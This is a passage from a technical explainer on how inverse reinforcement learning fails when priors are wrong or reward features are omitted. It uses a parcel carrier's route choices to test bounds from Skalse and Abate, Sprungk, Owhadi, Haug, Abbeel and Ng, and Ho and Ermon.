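The learner's cost of 0.33 per minute has a squared error of about 0.45. The largest possible squared error is 1, so a bound of 5.6 is true but uninformative. The shorter argument from the previous section needs only the average curvature of the learner's model, so $c$ rises to 0.35 and the bound falls to 2.9, which is still above the largest possible error.

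A tighter bound wouldn't solve the problem either. If the learner sees only motorway-or-road days, the divergence is zero, so the bound is zero, and the learner finds the correct penalty of 1 per minute. But it would still take the 9-minute route with 50 animals over the clear 10-minute one. The theorem guarantees only that the weight on minutes is right. We removed his concern for animals from the reward by calling it a quirk, so disturbing 50 of them no longer counts as a mistake.

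The same move can change the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one. The learner that sees only road-or-meadow days, for example, concludes that the carrier enjoys long trips. In that environment, its reward is at a distance of 0 from his true reward, because the road scores 1 higher than the meadow under both. If we decide that he really values only minutes, the meadow scores higher under the true reward and the distance becomes 1, the largest possible, even though the carrier's behavior and the learner's answer are unchanged.

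Sometimes the quirk is the right explanation. If the carrier avoids the meadow only because he wrongly believes it takes 11 minutes, then he cares only about minutes, and a bound on the weight on minutes is what we want. But we have to establish this separately before applying the theorem.

### Letting the reward be any function of the state

Another response is to drop the feature list and let $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ contain every possible reward function. The learner can then give each action in each state its own reward, so no feature of the state can be missing. Skalse and Abate prove many of their results for this case.

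This works for the carrier's original routes. An unrestricted Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the motorway is better than the road by 4 and that the road is better than the meadow by 1. It never recorded an animal, but the meadow always has exactly one, so the learner can include the penalty for disturbing it in the reward for taking the meadow.

But "every function of the state" means every function of the learner's states, and the learner may treat situations that differ in a way that matters as the same state.

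Suppose that the motorway is closed and that the meadow is empty on three days out of four. On the other days, four animals graze there. The carrier can see the meadow before he chooses, but the learner records only that he is at the junction and which way he goes.

| Situation | Share of days | Reward for road | Reward for meadow | How often he takes the meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow empty | 75% | −10 | −8 | 88.1% |
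| Four animals in the meadow | 25% | −10 | −20 | 0.005% |
| Average over all days | 100% | −10 | −11 | 66.1% |

The learner observes that the carrier takes the meadow 66.1% of the time. With the correct $\beta$ of 1, it infers that the meadow is better than the road by $\ln(0.661/0.339)$, or about 0.67. If it acts on this, it takes the meadow every day, disturbs an average of one animal per trip, and earns an average true reward of −11, compared with −10 for always taking the road. The carrier himself earns about −8.68, despite his occasional mistakes, and almost never disturbs an animal.

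So the learner reverses the correct ranking even between always taking the road and always taking the meadow. It has the right temperature parameter and unlimited data, and it can return any reward function on its states. The image condition also holds, because a Boltzmann model with unrestricted rewards can produce a 66.1% chance of taking the meadow. Someone who checked the theorems' conditions using only the learner's description of the world would find nothing wrong.

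The true reward is again missing from $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, because it isn't a function of the learner's states. The averages of −10 and −11 can't replace it, because they don't determine how the carrier behaves. If the meadow had exactly one animal every day, the averages would be the same, but he would take the meadow 26.9% of the time instead of 66.1%. The framework requires $g$ to give one policy for each reward function, and here one reward function corresponds to at least two policies.

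Skalse and Abate suggest handling demonstrators like this by listing all the policies that might go with each reward, and calling $f$ robust only if it is robust to every function that picks one policy from each list. The Boltzmann learner fails this test because one possible choice, 66.1%, leads it to the wrong ranking. That result is correct, but we can reach it only if we already know that the learner's single state covers two kinds of day. Skalse and Abate assume in their theorems that a Markov decision process describes the environment, and they leave partially observable environments to future work.

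If the learner recorded whether animals were in the meadow, it would have two states at the junction and would infer the right preference in each, with the meadow better by 2 when it is empty and the road better by 10 when animals are there.

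## What robustness to a wrong prior covers

More data can correct a wrong prior if the prior gives some probability to rewards close to the true one and the demonstrator's behavior distinguishes the true reward from the alternatives.

The general result behind this is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Suppose a learner's candidates differ only in finitely many numbers, such as the weights on a list of features, and no two candidates predict the same data. If one of them produced the data, then under some technical conditions the posterior narrows around it as data accumulate and comes to look like a normal distribution. Sprungk (2019) notes in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* that the posterior narrows around the truth for any prior whose support contains the truth, meaning that the prior gives every neighborhood of the truth positive probability.

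Cromwell's rule is to give every neighborhood of every candidate some probability. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) points out that this is not always enough when there are infinitely many unknowns, because whether the posterior converges to the truth then depends on subtle details of the setup. A learner with a fixed list of features avoids this problem, but one whose reward can be any function of a continuous position may not.

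### How many choices it takes to overturn a bad prior

Suppose a learner knows that the carrier's cost per minute is 1 and his $\beta$ is 1, and has to infer $c$, the carrier's cost per animal disturbed. On days when the carrier chooses between the road and the meadow, the meadow saves two minutes but disturbs one animal, so he takes the road with probability $\sigma(c-2)$. The true $c$ is 3, and the learner's prior for $c$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

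This prior is bad because the true cost is six standard deviations from its mean. The learner assigns a probability of only about 1 in 30,000 to a cost above 2, where the road becomes the better route.

A normal approximation shows how fast the data correct it. Near the true value, each choice adds 0.731 × 0.269 ≈ 0.197 to the curvature of the log-likelihood, and the prior contributes 1/0.5² = 4. The estimate is an average of the true cost and the prior mean, weighted by these amounts:

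$$\hat c \approx \frac{0.197\,n \times 3 + 4 \times 0}{0.197\,n + 4}.$$

| Road-or-meadow choices | Estimated cost per animal | Route the learner prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | meadow |
| 20 | 1.5 | meadow |
| 200 | 2.7 | road |
| 2,000 | 2.97 | road |

The estimate passes 2 after about 41 choices under this approximation, and the exact peak of the posterior passes 2 after about 35 typical choices. Making the prior more confident by halving its standard deviation would quadruple the number of choices needed to overturn it.

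So even a very bad prior does little lasting damage here. But the learner already had the right behavior model and an animal count for every trip, and the choices it observed depended on that count.

### When the data can't overrule the prior

Suppose the learner also doesn't know the carrier's cost per minute, $w$, and sees only days when the carrier chooses between the road and the meadow. The carrier's choices then reveal only the difference in cost between the two routes, $c - 2w = 1$. The true costs of 1 per minute and 3 per animal satisfy this equation, but so do infinitely many other pairs.

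The learner has the same prior for $c$ as before, and its prior for $w$ is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With unlimited data, it rules out every pair that doesn't satisfy the equation, and the relative probabilities of the remaining pairs depend only on the prior. The most probable pair is a cost of 0.6 per animal and −0.2 per minute. The learner is about 81% confident that the carrier enjoys long trips, and observing more road-or-meadow days won't change this.

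The prior for minutes was centered on the right answer. The learner moved away from it because its prior for animals made a penalty of 3 very unlikely, and a taste for long trips could also explain why he takes the road. It would now choose the 10-minute road over the 6-minute motorway.

This is partial identifiability again. Enough motorway-or-road days would correct both estimates, because the carrier's choices then depend only on $w$.

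### The difference between one in a million and zero

A learner that starts out almost certain that animals don't matter can still learn quickly that they do. Suppose it is given the cost per minute, and its prior puts a probability of one in a million on a cost per animal of 3 and the rest on 0. If the cost per animal were 0, the carrier would take the road 11.9% of the time. He actually takes it 73.1% of the time, so each choice multiplies the odds in favor of 3 by about 2.7 on average. The odds are even after about 14 choices and better than a million to one in favor of 3 by 28.

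If the prior probability were one in a trillion, about 28 choices would bring the odds to even, but if it were zero, no number of choices would raise it.

The learner can get stuck even when its prior allows some positive costs. If the normal prior from before excludes only costs above 2, the posterior concentrates just below 2 as data accumulate, where the predictions come closest to the carrier's behavior. The learner will never rate the road above the meadow, although 35 choices could correct the almost identical prior without the cutoff.

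By requiring the truth to be in the prior's support, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem excludes both a prior of zero and an omitted feature.

### When the rule for choosing a reward makes no difference

Skalse and Abate have a result that can sound like robustness to a wrong prior. Their definition of robustness covers every reward that fits the observed policy, which may seem too strict, because a real algorithm returns only some of them. In their longer 2024 paper, they therefore add a rule $I$ that picks one reward for each policy, and they require the chosen reward to explain the policy exactly:

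$$f(I(\pi)) = \pi \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ the model can produce.}$$

The rule a learner uses to choose among the rewards that fit the data is called its inductive bias. A Bayesian learner with unlimited data can follow such a rule by returning the reward with the highest prior density among those that fit.

Theorem 79 shows that a behavior model is robust to the same errors when the learner uses $I$ as it is under the original definition. This is true whether robustness requires the same optimal policies or the same ranking of all policies.

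If the original guarantee holds, every reward that fits is equivalent to the true one, so any choice among them is safe. Conversely, a rule can succeed for every demonstrator only if all the rewards that fit are equivalent. To see why, suppose that two rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, give the same policy under the learner's model. The rule's only input is the policy, so it returns the same reward for both. If the rule always succeeds when the model is correct, that reward is equivalent to both $R_1$ and $R_2$, so they are equivalent to each other.

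When Skalse and Abate measure the error as a distance, the rule for choosing among the rewards that fit a policy can matter a little. If those rewards are up to $2\epsilon$ apart, a rule that picks one in the middle might keep the error within $\epsilon$. No rule can reduce the worst-case error by more than half this way. For the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, all the rewards that fit a policy are at a STARC distance of zero from one another, so the rule doesn't affect the error.

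Theorem 79 doesn't prove that priors are harmless. It concerns unlimited data, so it doesn't cover the learner that still preferred the meadow after 20 choices. It also doesn't apply to a prior that excludes animals. On a mix of both kinds of day, no reward based only on minutes explains the carrier's behavior exactly, so a learner with this prior can't satisfy the equation above, which means the prior isn't an inductive bias in the theorem's sense.

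### A guarantee for the likely rewards

The high-probability guarantee mentioned earlier, which Skalse and Abate sketch in their first paper, has three requirements:

1. There is a set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ of likely rewards that contains the true reward with probability $1-\delta$.
2. The learner returns a reward from $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ whenever some reward in the set fits the observed policy.
3. The learner's behavior model is robust on $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ to the process that really produces the behavior.

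The learned reward is then equivalent to the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. One example is a set of sparse rewards, which are zero in most situations. If people's rewards are usually sparse and the learner looks for a sparse reward that explains their behavior, the behavior model only needs to be robust on sparse rewards.

The argument needs assumptions about both the demonstrator and the learner. Skalse and Abate explain in the 2024 paper why assuming that strange demonstrators are rare wouldn't be enough. Under their theorems about a wrong discount factor or transition function, every true reward, however ordinary, has a very different counterpart that would fit the same behavior, so ruling out demonstrators with strange rewards doesn't stop the learner from returning one.

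The probability in the first requirement is the real chance that a demonstrator has a reward in the set, which may be very different from the probability under the learner's prior. Under the normal prior above, the probability that the cost per animal is at most 2 is 99.997%, so a designer who trusted this prior might choose these costs as $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ and report a $\delta$ of 0.00003. If one carrier in five has a cost of 3, the real $\delta$ is at least 0.2.

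The argument therefore doesn't show that a learner is robust to a wrong prior, because we can't use the argument without knowing how likely the rewards in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ really are. The first paper leaves particular, known priors to future work, and the 2024 paper still describes its results on them as preliminary.

### How far a small change in the prior can move the posterior

Work on Bayesian statistics in general addresses wrong priors more directly. Sprungk compares two learners that see the same data and have the same likelihood but start from different priors. He measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. His Theorem 8 gives the bound

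$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{posterior}_1, \text{posterior}_2) \;\le\; \frac{2}{Z}\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{prior}_1, \text{prior}_2).$$

$Z$ is the likelihood, scaled so that its highest value is 1, averaged over the first prior. A small $Z$ means that most of what was likely under that prior fits the data very badly.

For the carrier's learner with the normal prior, $2/Z$ is about 43,000 after 20 typical road-or-meadow choices and about 90 million after 200. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so after 20 choices the bound is informative only if the two priors are less than about 1/43,000 apart.

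Sprungk's bound gets weaker as data accumulate, even though the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that priors matter less with more data. He argues that the posterior's growing sensitivity to the prior is real. If a prior spreads its probability continuously, you can remove a tiny neighborhood of the truth and hardly change the prior in total variation. With enough data, the original posterior concentrates on the truth, while the posterior from the altered prior has to concentrate somewhere else.

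For example, the prior that excludes costs above 2 is only 0.00003 away from the full normal prior, but the two posteriors are about 0.13 apart after 20 choices and almost 1 apart after 200. By then, one learner assigns nearly all its probability to costs above 2, and the other assigns them none. More data brings the posteriors together only if both priors have the truth in their support. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) builds on Sprungk's results and studies changes to both the prior and the likelihood.

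The bound gives no information for an omitted feature, even before any data arrive. A prior that omits the animal feature puts all its probability on an animal cost of exactly 0, while any prior with a continuous density over animal costs gives that value probability 0. The distance between the two priors is therefore 1, the largest possible. Since $Z$ can't be more than 1, the bound on the distance between the posteriors is at least 2, which every pair of distributions satisfies.

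The distance is 1 even if the continuous prior has a standard deviation of 0.001 and makes almost the same predictions at first. Total variation depends only on how much probability mass the two priors share, and these share none. The Hellinger distance and the KL divergence, which Sprungk also uses, have the same problem.

Sprungk also studies the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance describes the omission better. The prior that excludes animals is about 0.4 from the normal prior and much closer to the very narrow one. For a bounded range of costs, he proves a stability bound in this distance too. But after 20 choices, his upper bound on the distance between the carrier learner's two posteriors is above 8,000, while the real distance is about 1.6. With more data, the real distance approaches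 3, the whole cost that the first learner leaves out.

### When a tiny change to the model reverses the conclusion

Owhadi and colleagues prove a more worrying result, which they call brittleness, about changes to the model as well as the prior. If the measurements are continuous and precise enough, an arbitrarily small change to the model can move the estimate of any chosen quantity to either end of the range the prior allowed, however many measurements there are.

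One of their examples is estimating the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single measurement very close to 0.5. Each candidate distribution has a parameter $\theta$, and its average is near 1 when $\theta$ is near 1. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the posterior estimate of the average is 0.5. They then change the model so that for every $\theta$ below 0.999, values in a very narrow interval around the measurement are a billion times less likely. The measurement is now far more likely when $\theta$ is at least 0.999, so the estimate jumps to almost 1. Because the interval is so narrow, the two models are nearly identical in total variation.

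Hong and colleagues use much the same construction in their discouraging theorem, except that their demonstrator is a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval. Both constructions need continuous data. The carrier chooses between two routes, and each of his choices has a substantial probability, so no small change to the model can make what he did a billion times less likely. Owhadi and colleagues state that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. This robustness doesn't help a learner whose prior excludes costs above 2, because that prior removes candidates entirely, whereas a brittleness perturbation only slightly changes what each candidate predicts.

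Sprungk explains why his stability bounds don't contradict this. Owhadi and colleagues count two models as close if each candidate predicts nearly the same distribution of data under both. The probability of the observed measurement can still differ enormously between two such models. Sprungk instead compares how well each candidate explains the observed data under the two models, and by this measure the model with the gap is far from the original.

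The harmful model in a brittleness result has a gap exactly where the measurement fell, and nobody choosing a model in advance would know where to put it. Owhadi and colleagues reply to this objection that the worst cases in any sensitivity analysis depend on the data. They also argue that learning requires some sensitivity to the data. If every candidate gives the data the same probability, as on motorway-or-road days for the cost per animal, a learner can neither be misled by the data nor learn from them.

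They quantify this in another example, where the estimate is at most 0.5 under every allowed prior before any data arrive. If the candidates' probabilities for the data can differ from a reference value by a factor of 2 in either direction, the worst-case estimate after seeing the data is 0.8. With a factor of 10, it is 0.99. But they accept that worst-case ranges are not the only way to measure robustness. For a designer who fixes the model before collecting data, the example with the gap is better read as showing a limit on what can be proved than as something likely to happen by accident.

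### Trying many priors at once

Robust Bayesian analysis deals with an uncertain prior by repeating the inference with a whole class of priors and checking how much the conclusions vary. A common class consists of all mixtures that give weight $1-\epsilon$ to a reference prior and weight $\epsilon$ to any distribution.

This can expose a wrongly certain prior. Suppose the reference prior puts all its probability on an animal cost of 0, and $\epsilon$ is one in a million. Sprungk quotes an exact formula for the resulting range of posterior probabilities. After 20 typical road-or-meadow choices, the probability that the cost is above 2 can be anything from 0 to 99.8%, depending on where the last millionth of the prior probability goes. Someone who saw this range would know not to trust the reference prior's certainty that animals don't matter.

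The analysis succeeds because some priors in the class give probability to a positive animal cost, which is possible only if the learner has animal counts. Suppose the learner recorded only minutes and saw equal numbers of both kinds of day. The analyst could then vary only the prior for the cost per minute. With enough data, every prior in the class would lead to the same estimate of 0.33, provided the reference prior doesn't exclude it. The analyst would correctly conclude that the result hardly depends on the prior, but the learner would still prefer the meadow.

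## Performance bounds that include a term for the omitted features

A few theorems limit how much worse a learner can perform because of an omitted feature, which none of the results covered so far does. These theorems are about apprenticeship learning, where the learner only has to act about as well as the demonstrator, even if its reward is wrong.

Performance bounds with a term for omitted features build on Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that a learner matching the demonstrator's feature expectations gets about as much reward as the demonstrator. That guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

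### Matching the minutes but not the animals

Suppose all three routes are open every day, and the carrier splits his trips evenly between the motorway and the road. This isn't optimal, but Abbeel and Ng don't require an optimal demonstrator. His trips average 8 minutes and disturb no animals, so his average true reward is −8. A learner that records only minutes and always takes the meadow also averages 8 minutes. If the guarantee applied, this learner would earn as much as the carrier, but it earns −11 per trip, which is 3 less.

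The algorithm from Abbeel and Ng could really return this policy. It starts with a randomly chosen policy and then repeats two steps:

1. Look for the weights that give the demonstrator the largest lead over every policy found so far. If this lead is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
2. Find the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.

At the end, the algorithm can mix the collected policies to match the demonstrator's averages. If the first policy is "always take the meadow", the algorithm stops immediately, because no weight on minutes makes the carrier score higher than that policy. If the first policy is "always take the motorway", the carrier's longer average time leads to a positive weight on minutes, which adds the road to the collection. An even mixture of the two then copies him perfectly. So the learner loses either 3 per trip or nothing, depending on the random start,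 and more recordings of the carrier wouldn't change this.

A maximum-entropy learner picks the most random policy that averages 8 minutes per trip. It takes each route a third of the time, disturbs an animal on about a third of its trips and loses an average of 1 per trip.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example in which the learner may do the opposite of what its teacher wants. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner observes only one feature, whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. A policy that goes left and alternates between the first two has the same average for this feature, so the learner may match its teacher's average by going to the two worst cells.

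The teacher can reduce this risk by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell to its right. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its left, which is bad, but less so than staying at the far left.

### A bound based on the residual

Abbeel and Ng consider a true reward that the features can't fully express:

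$$R^\star(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) + e(s).$$

The residual $e(s)$ is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. They claim that their algorithm then does worse than the demonstrator by at most an amount of the order of the largest residual, $\max_s |e(s)|$. Their paper states this without a proof, but the proof is short:

1. The value of a policy under the true reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$ plus the expected discounted total of the residuals along its path.
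2. If the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's and the length of $w$ is at most 1, the first part differs between them by at most $\epsilon$.
3. Each policy's residual total is at most $\max_s |e(s)|\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \max_s |e(s)|/(1-\gamma)$ in size. In the worst case, the demonstrator's total is this large and positive while the learner's is this large and negative.

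Writing $J$ for the value under the true reward, $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\pi_L$ for the learner's, this gives

$$|J(\pi_D) - J(\pi_L)| \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{2\,\max_s |e(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same factor appears in the main theorem of *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007). They choose the weights that minimize the largest residual and call that minimum the representation error.

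With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, so a largest residual of 0.05 limits the loss from the omission to 10. Rewards also add up over time, so if every reward is between −1 and 1, two policies can differ in value by up to 200. The limit is 5% of that range.

The carrier's choice has only one step, so the factor is 2. With a weight of −1 per minute, the residual is −3 for the meadow and 0 for the other routes, which gives a bound of 6. If we also subtract 1.5 from the fitted reward for every trip, the residual becomes 1.5 for the motorway and the road and −1.5 for the meadow, and the bound falls to 3. The subtraction doesn't affect the comparison between policies, because every policy makes one trip.

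This is exactly what the learner loses by always taking the meadow, so the bound is as tight as possible. However, the meadow is the worst of the three routes, so no policy can do more than 3 worse than the carrier's average of −8, and every policy satisfies the bound.

If the carrier's dislike of animals were only 0.1 per animal, the bound would be 0.1. The worst policy would then be to always take the road, which would lose 2, so the bound would guarantee that a learner matching his minutes avoids most of that loss.

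The residual bound uses the largest residual in any state, even if nobody visits that state. Suppose the environment also includes the 9-minute route with 50 animals. The bound rises to 150, although the carrier's behavior hasn't changed. The higher bound reflects a real risk, because a learner that takes this route on two thirds of its trips and the motorway on the rest also averages 8 minutes but loses 100 per trip.

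### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that matches feature averages also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Syed and Schapire avoid this by assuming that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, which fixes the sign of its weight. Their algorithm looks for a policy that beats the demonstrator by as much as possible under the least favorable weights with those signs. In a driving simulation, they demonstrated fast driving with 1.1 collisions per second. The version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm they tested also had 1.1 collisions per second, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5.

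The improvement is guaranteed only up to the representation error. Suppose the motorway is closed and the carrier takes the road 73.1% of the time, as before. A learner told only that long trips are bad would always take the meadow. It would save an average of 1.46 minutes per trip but disturb 0.73 more animals, so its true reward would be 0.73 lower than the carrier's. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the lead of 1.46 from shorter trips minus a bound of 3 for the omitted animals is −1.54, which allows a loss of up to 1.54.

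### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of some full list of features, but that the learner sees only part of the list or some combinations of its entries. A matrix $A$ turns the full features into what the learner sees. Some changes in the feature totals make no difference to what it sees, such as one more animal if it records only minutes. These changes form the kernel of $A$, written $\ker A$. With the true weights $w^\star$ scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is

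$$\rho = \max_{v\in\ker A,\ \lVert v\rVert\le 1} w^\star\cdot v.$$

It equals the length of the part of $w^\star$ in directions the learner can't see. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that matters and 1 if the learner sees nothing that matters, as in the row of five cells.

Their Theorem 1 says that if the feature expectations of the learner and the demonstrator differ by less than $\epsilon$ in the learner's view, then

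$$|J(\pi_D)-J(\pi_L)| \;<\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho\cdot\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi).$$

Here $\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi)$ is the largest distance between the full feature expectations of any two policies. The number $\sigma(A)$ describes how much $A$ can shrink a visible difference and is 1 if the learner simply sees some features and not others.

The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a visible part and an invisible part orthogonal to it. The visible part is shorter than $\epsilon/\sigma(A)$, so with weights of length 1 it changes the value by at most $\epsilon/\sigma(A)$. The length of the invisible part is at most the diameter, and it is multiplied only by the invisible part of the weights, which has length $\rho$, so it changes the value by at most $\rho$ times the diameter.

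For the carrier, the true weights of −1 and −3 have length $\sqrt{10}$, so the teaching risk is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$. The two policies furthest apart are to always take the motorway and to always take the road, and they differ by 4 minutes. The bound is 0.95 × 4 ≈ 3.8 with the weights scaled to length 1, and multiplying by $\sqrt{10}$ to undo the scaling gives 12. If the weight per animal were −0.1 instead of −3, the teaching risk would be about 0.10 and the bound would be 0.4.

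| | Cost of 3 per animal | Cost of 0.1 per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from always taking the meadow | 3 | 0.1 |
| Loss from the worst policy | 3 | 2 |
| Residual bound | 3 | 0.1 |
| Teaching risk | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Bound from teaching risk | 12 | 0.4 |

When the match is exact, Haug and colleagues give a sharper bound that replaces the diameter with the actual distance between the two policies' feature expectations. The carrier and the learner that always takes the meadow differ by one animal per trip, so this bound gives 3, which is the true loss, but calculating it requires counting the animals.

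The teaching risk also depends on the units. If we measure the trips in hours, the carrier's weight on time becomes −60 per hour and the teaching risk falls from 0.95 to 0.05, although neither he nor the learner has changed. The bound also falls, from 12 to about 3, but it still equals the worst possible loss. So a small teaching risk isn't reassuring by itself, and we need to multiply it by the diameter.

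Another weakness is that the theorem's bound does not shrink when listed features track the missing one. If every route had one animal for every two minutes, a learner that matched the carrier's minutes would also match his animals and lose nothing. A weight of −2.5 per minute would express his reward exactly, so the residual bound would be zero. With time measured in minutes, the teaching risk would still be 0.95, and the theorem's bound would be about 13.

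The teaching-risk bound is tighter than the residual bound when the omitted feature has a severe effect but is rare under every policy. Its diameter term depends on how much policies can change the feature's average, whereas the residual bound counts the effect in the rare state in full, regardless of how seldom that state occurs.

Haug and colleagues also prove that if the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary and the teaching risk is above zero, an optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. This result doesn't apply to the carrier, because the set for its three routes is a triangle. The motorway is the carrier's best route, and it is also best for someone who cares only about minutes. Theorem 1 doesn't require a smooth boundary.

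### Who can calculate the teaching risk?

Haug and colleagues tested learners on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features and gave them random partial views of those features. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners with a high teaching risk also did well, especially with little discounting, where knowing about one good place is enough even if it is far away. Haug and colleagues conclude that their bound is generally too cautious.

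A teacher who knows the true weights and what the learner sees can choose, from a list of teachable features, the one that reduces the teaching risk most. This worked much better than teaching random features. Simulating the learner with each remaining feature to find the one that helped most worked only slightly better, but it takes much longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. The carrier could reduce the teaching risk to zero by having the learner count animals.

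Someone who has only the learner and its recordings can't calculate the teaching risk, because it depends on the weight of the missing feature. The residual bound has the same problem. To use either one, we need some other reason to think that what the features leave out can't matter much. A designer might have such a reason if, for example, the missing feature is the color of the parcels. If the missing feature could be animals, or something nobody has thought of, we have no number to put into the theorem's formula.

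### Matching every state visit

The learner could also avoid relying on a short feature list. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyze learners that match a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s\mid\pi).$$

The value of a policy under any reward on states and actions is the sum of $d_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, where $d_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under every such reward, including rewards that depend on omitted features. The carrier never takes the meadow, so a learner that matches his occupancy measure never takes it either, even if it doesn't know that there are animals there.

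Ho and Ermon prove that maximum causal entropy IRL produces exactly this match if the reward can be any function of state and action and the method does not favor any of these functions over the others. They also note that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy. The learner therefore copies the demonstrator's entire policy, including any mistakes, which is why omitted features do not harm its performance here.

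Small errors in the match cause only small losses. If the learner takes the meadow on 5% of its trips and splits the rest evenly, the differences in its visits add up to 0.1. For any one-step reward, the loss is at most this total times half the gap between the best and worst rewards. Here that bound is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, and the actual loss is 0.15.

But matching every visit takes much more data. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each state-action pair, their learner could express any reward. For rewards that depend only on the state, one feature per state is enough. In their grid experiment, that would mean 16,384 features instead of 64. The number of demonstrations their theorem requires is proportional to $k\ln(2k/\delta)$, where $k$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With $\delta$ = 0.05 and the same tolerance, the larger set of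 features requires about 440 times as many demonstrations.

In a large environment, the recordings will miss most states and actions, and Ho and Ermon explain that exact matching would then force the learner never to visit the missing ones. They therefore replace exact matching with a smooth penalty for mismatches. The protection then depends on which mismatches the penalty detects. If it considers only weighted sums of a few features, the learner is back to matching feature averages. Continuous environments have a similar problem because no list can have a feature for every state. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) states that in such environments "the recovered reward is only as good as the chosen basis", meaning the chosen set of features.

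Even an exact match doesn't help when the learner treats different situations as the same state, as with the meadow that was empty on some days. *RAIL* (2026) describes the same limit for students that can't distinguish states their teacher can. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) give bounds for demonstrators who act on information hidden from the learner.

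### When an exact copy is impossible

A learner may know everything the demonstrator knows and still be unable to do the same things. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* bounds the loss in this case for an algorithm that searches a finite set of policies for the one whose visits are closest to the demonstrator's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and plenty of data, the loss is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi}\,\lVert d_\pi - d_{\pi_D}\rVert_1,$$

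where the minimum is over the policies available to the learner and the visits are scaled to sum to 1. Because the bound compares visits directly, it covers every reward on states and actions within that range, whatever features the reward depends on. But no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if some available policy has a total mismatch below one third.

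Suppose the learner's van isn't allowed on the motorway. The carrier still makes half his trips by motorway and half by road, so the learner has to replace the motorway trips. If it always takes the road, the total mismatch is 1. If it takes the road half the time and the meadow half the time, the mismatch is also 1. Visit matching therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer the road, even if the meadow has 50 animals in it. To choose the less harmful substitute, the learner needs some information about the reward, and a missing feature can mislead it again there.

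The algorithm in this theorem is also impractical for large problems because it compares every pair of policies. The more practical algorithm in the same paper uses a learned reward to decide which mistakes matter most, but its guarantee requires the true reward to be in the learner's reward class.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds how far the learner's predicted behavior is from the demonstrator's. One term in the bound measures how badly a model from the learner's class fits the demonstrator, so it includes any misfit that an omitted feature causes. Unlike the teaching risk, this misfit can in principle be estimated from behavior alone. But a good fit means only that the learner can copy the demonstrator where it observed him. The learner in the carrier example fitted the road-or-meadow days perfectly by concluding that the carrier enjoys long trips.

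None of these bounds automatically applies to new environments. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends its guarantees for changed dynamics to demonstrators the learner can't fully copy, but the error term then uses the larger of the mismatches in the old and new environments. That term wouldn't be small if the learner matched the carrier closely on his usual routes but departed from his choices on new ones.

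## What happens when an incomplete learned reward is optimized

The performance bounds in the last section cover learners that stay close to the demonstrator. But as Hong and colleagues point out, people infer a reward function instead of cloning behavior because they don't know in advance which environments they will need it in. In a new environment, there is no demonstrator to match, and a planner goes wherever the learned reward is highest. The residual and teaching-risk bounds assume a match, so they no longer limit the planner's loss.

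Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward's parameters because some environment can magnify any small disagreement. Suppose a learner has both of the carrier's features but gets one weight slightly wrong, at −2.99 per animal instead of −3. It must choose between two new routes, the longer of which takes 2,995 extra minutes but avoids 1,000 animals. The longer route is better by 5 under the true reward but worse by 5 under the learned one, so the learner takes the shorter route and loses 5. With a thousand times as many minutes and animals, it would lose 5,000. The STARC distance that Skalse and Abate use is below 0.001 on the carrier's three original routes but 1 in this new environment.

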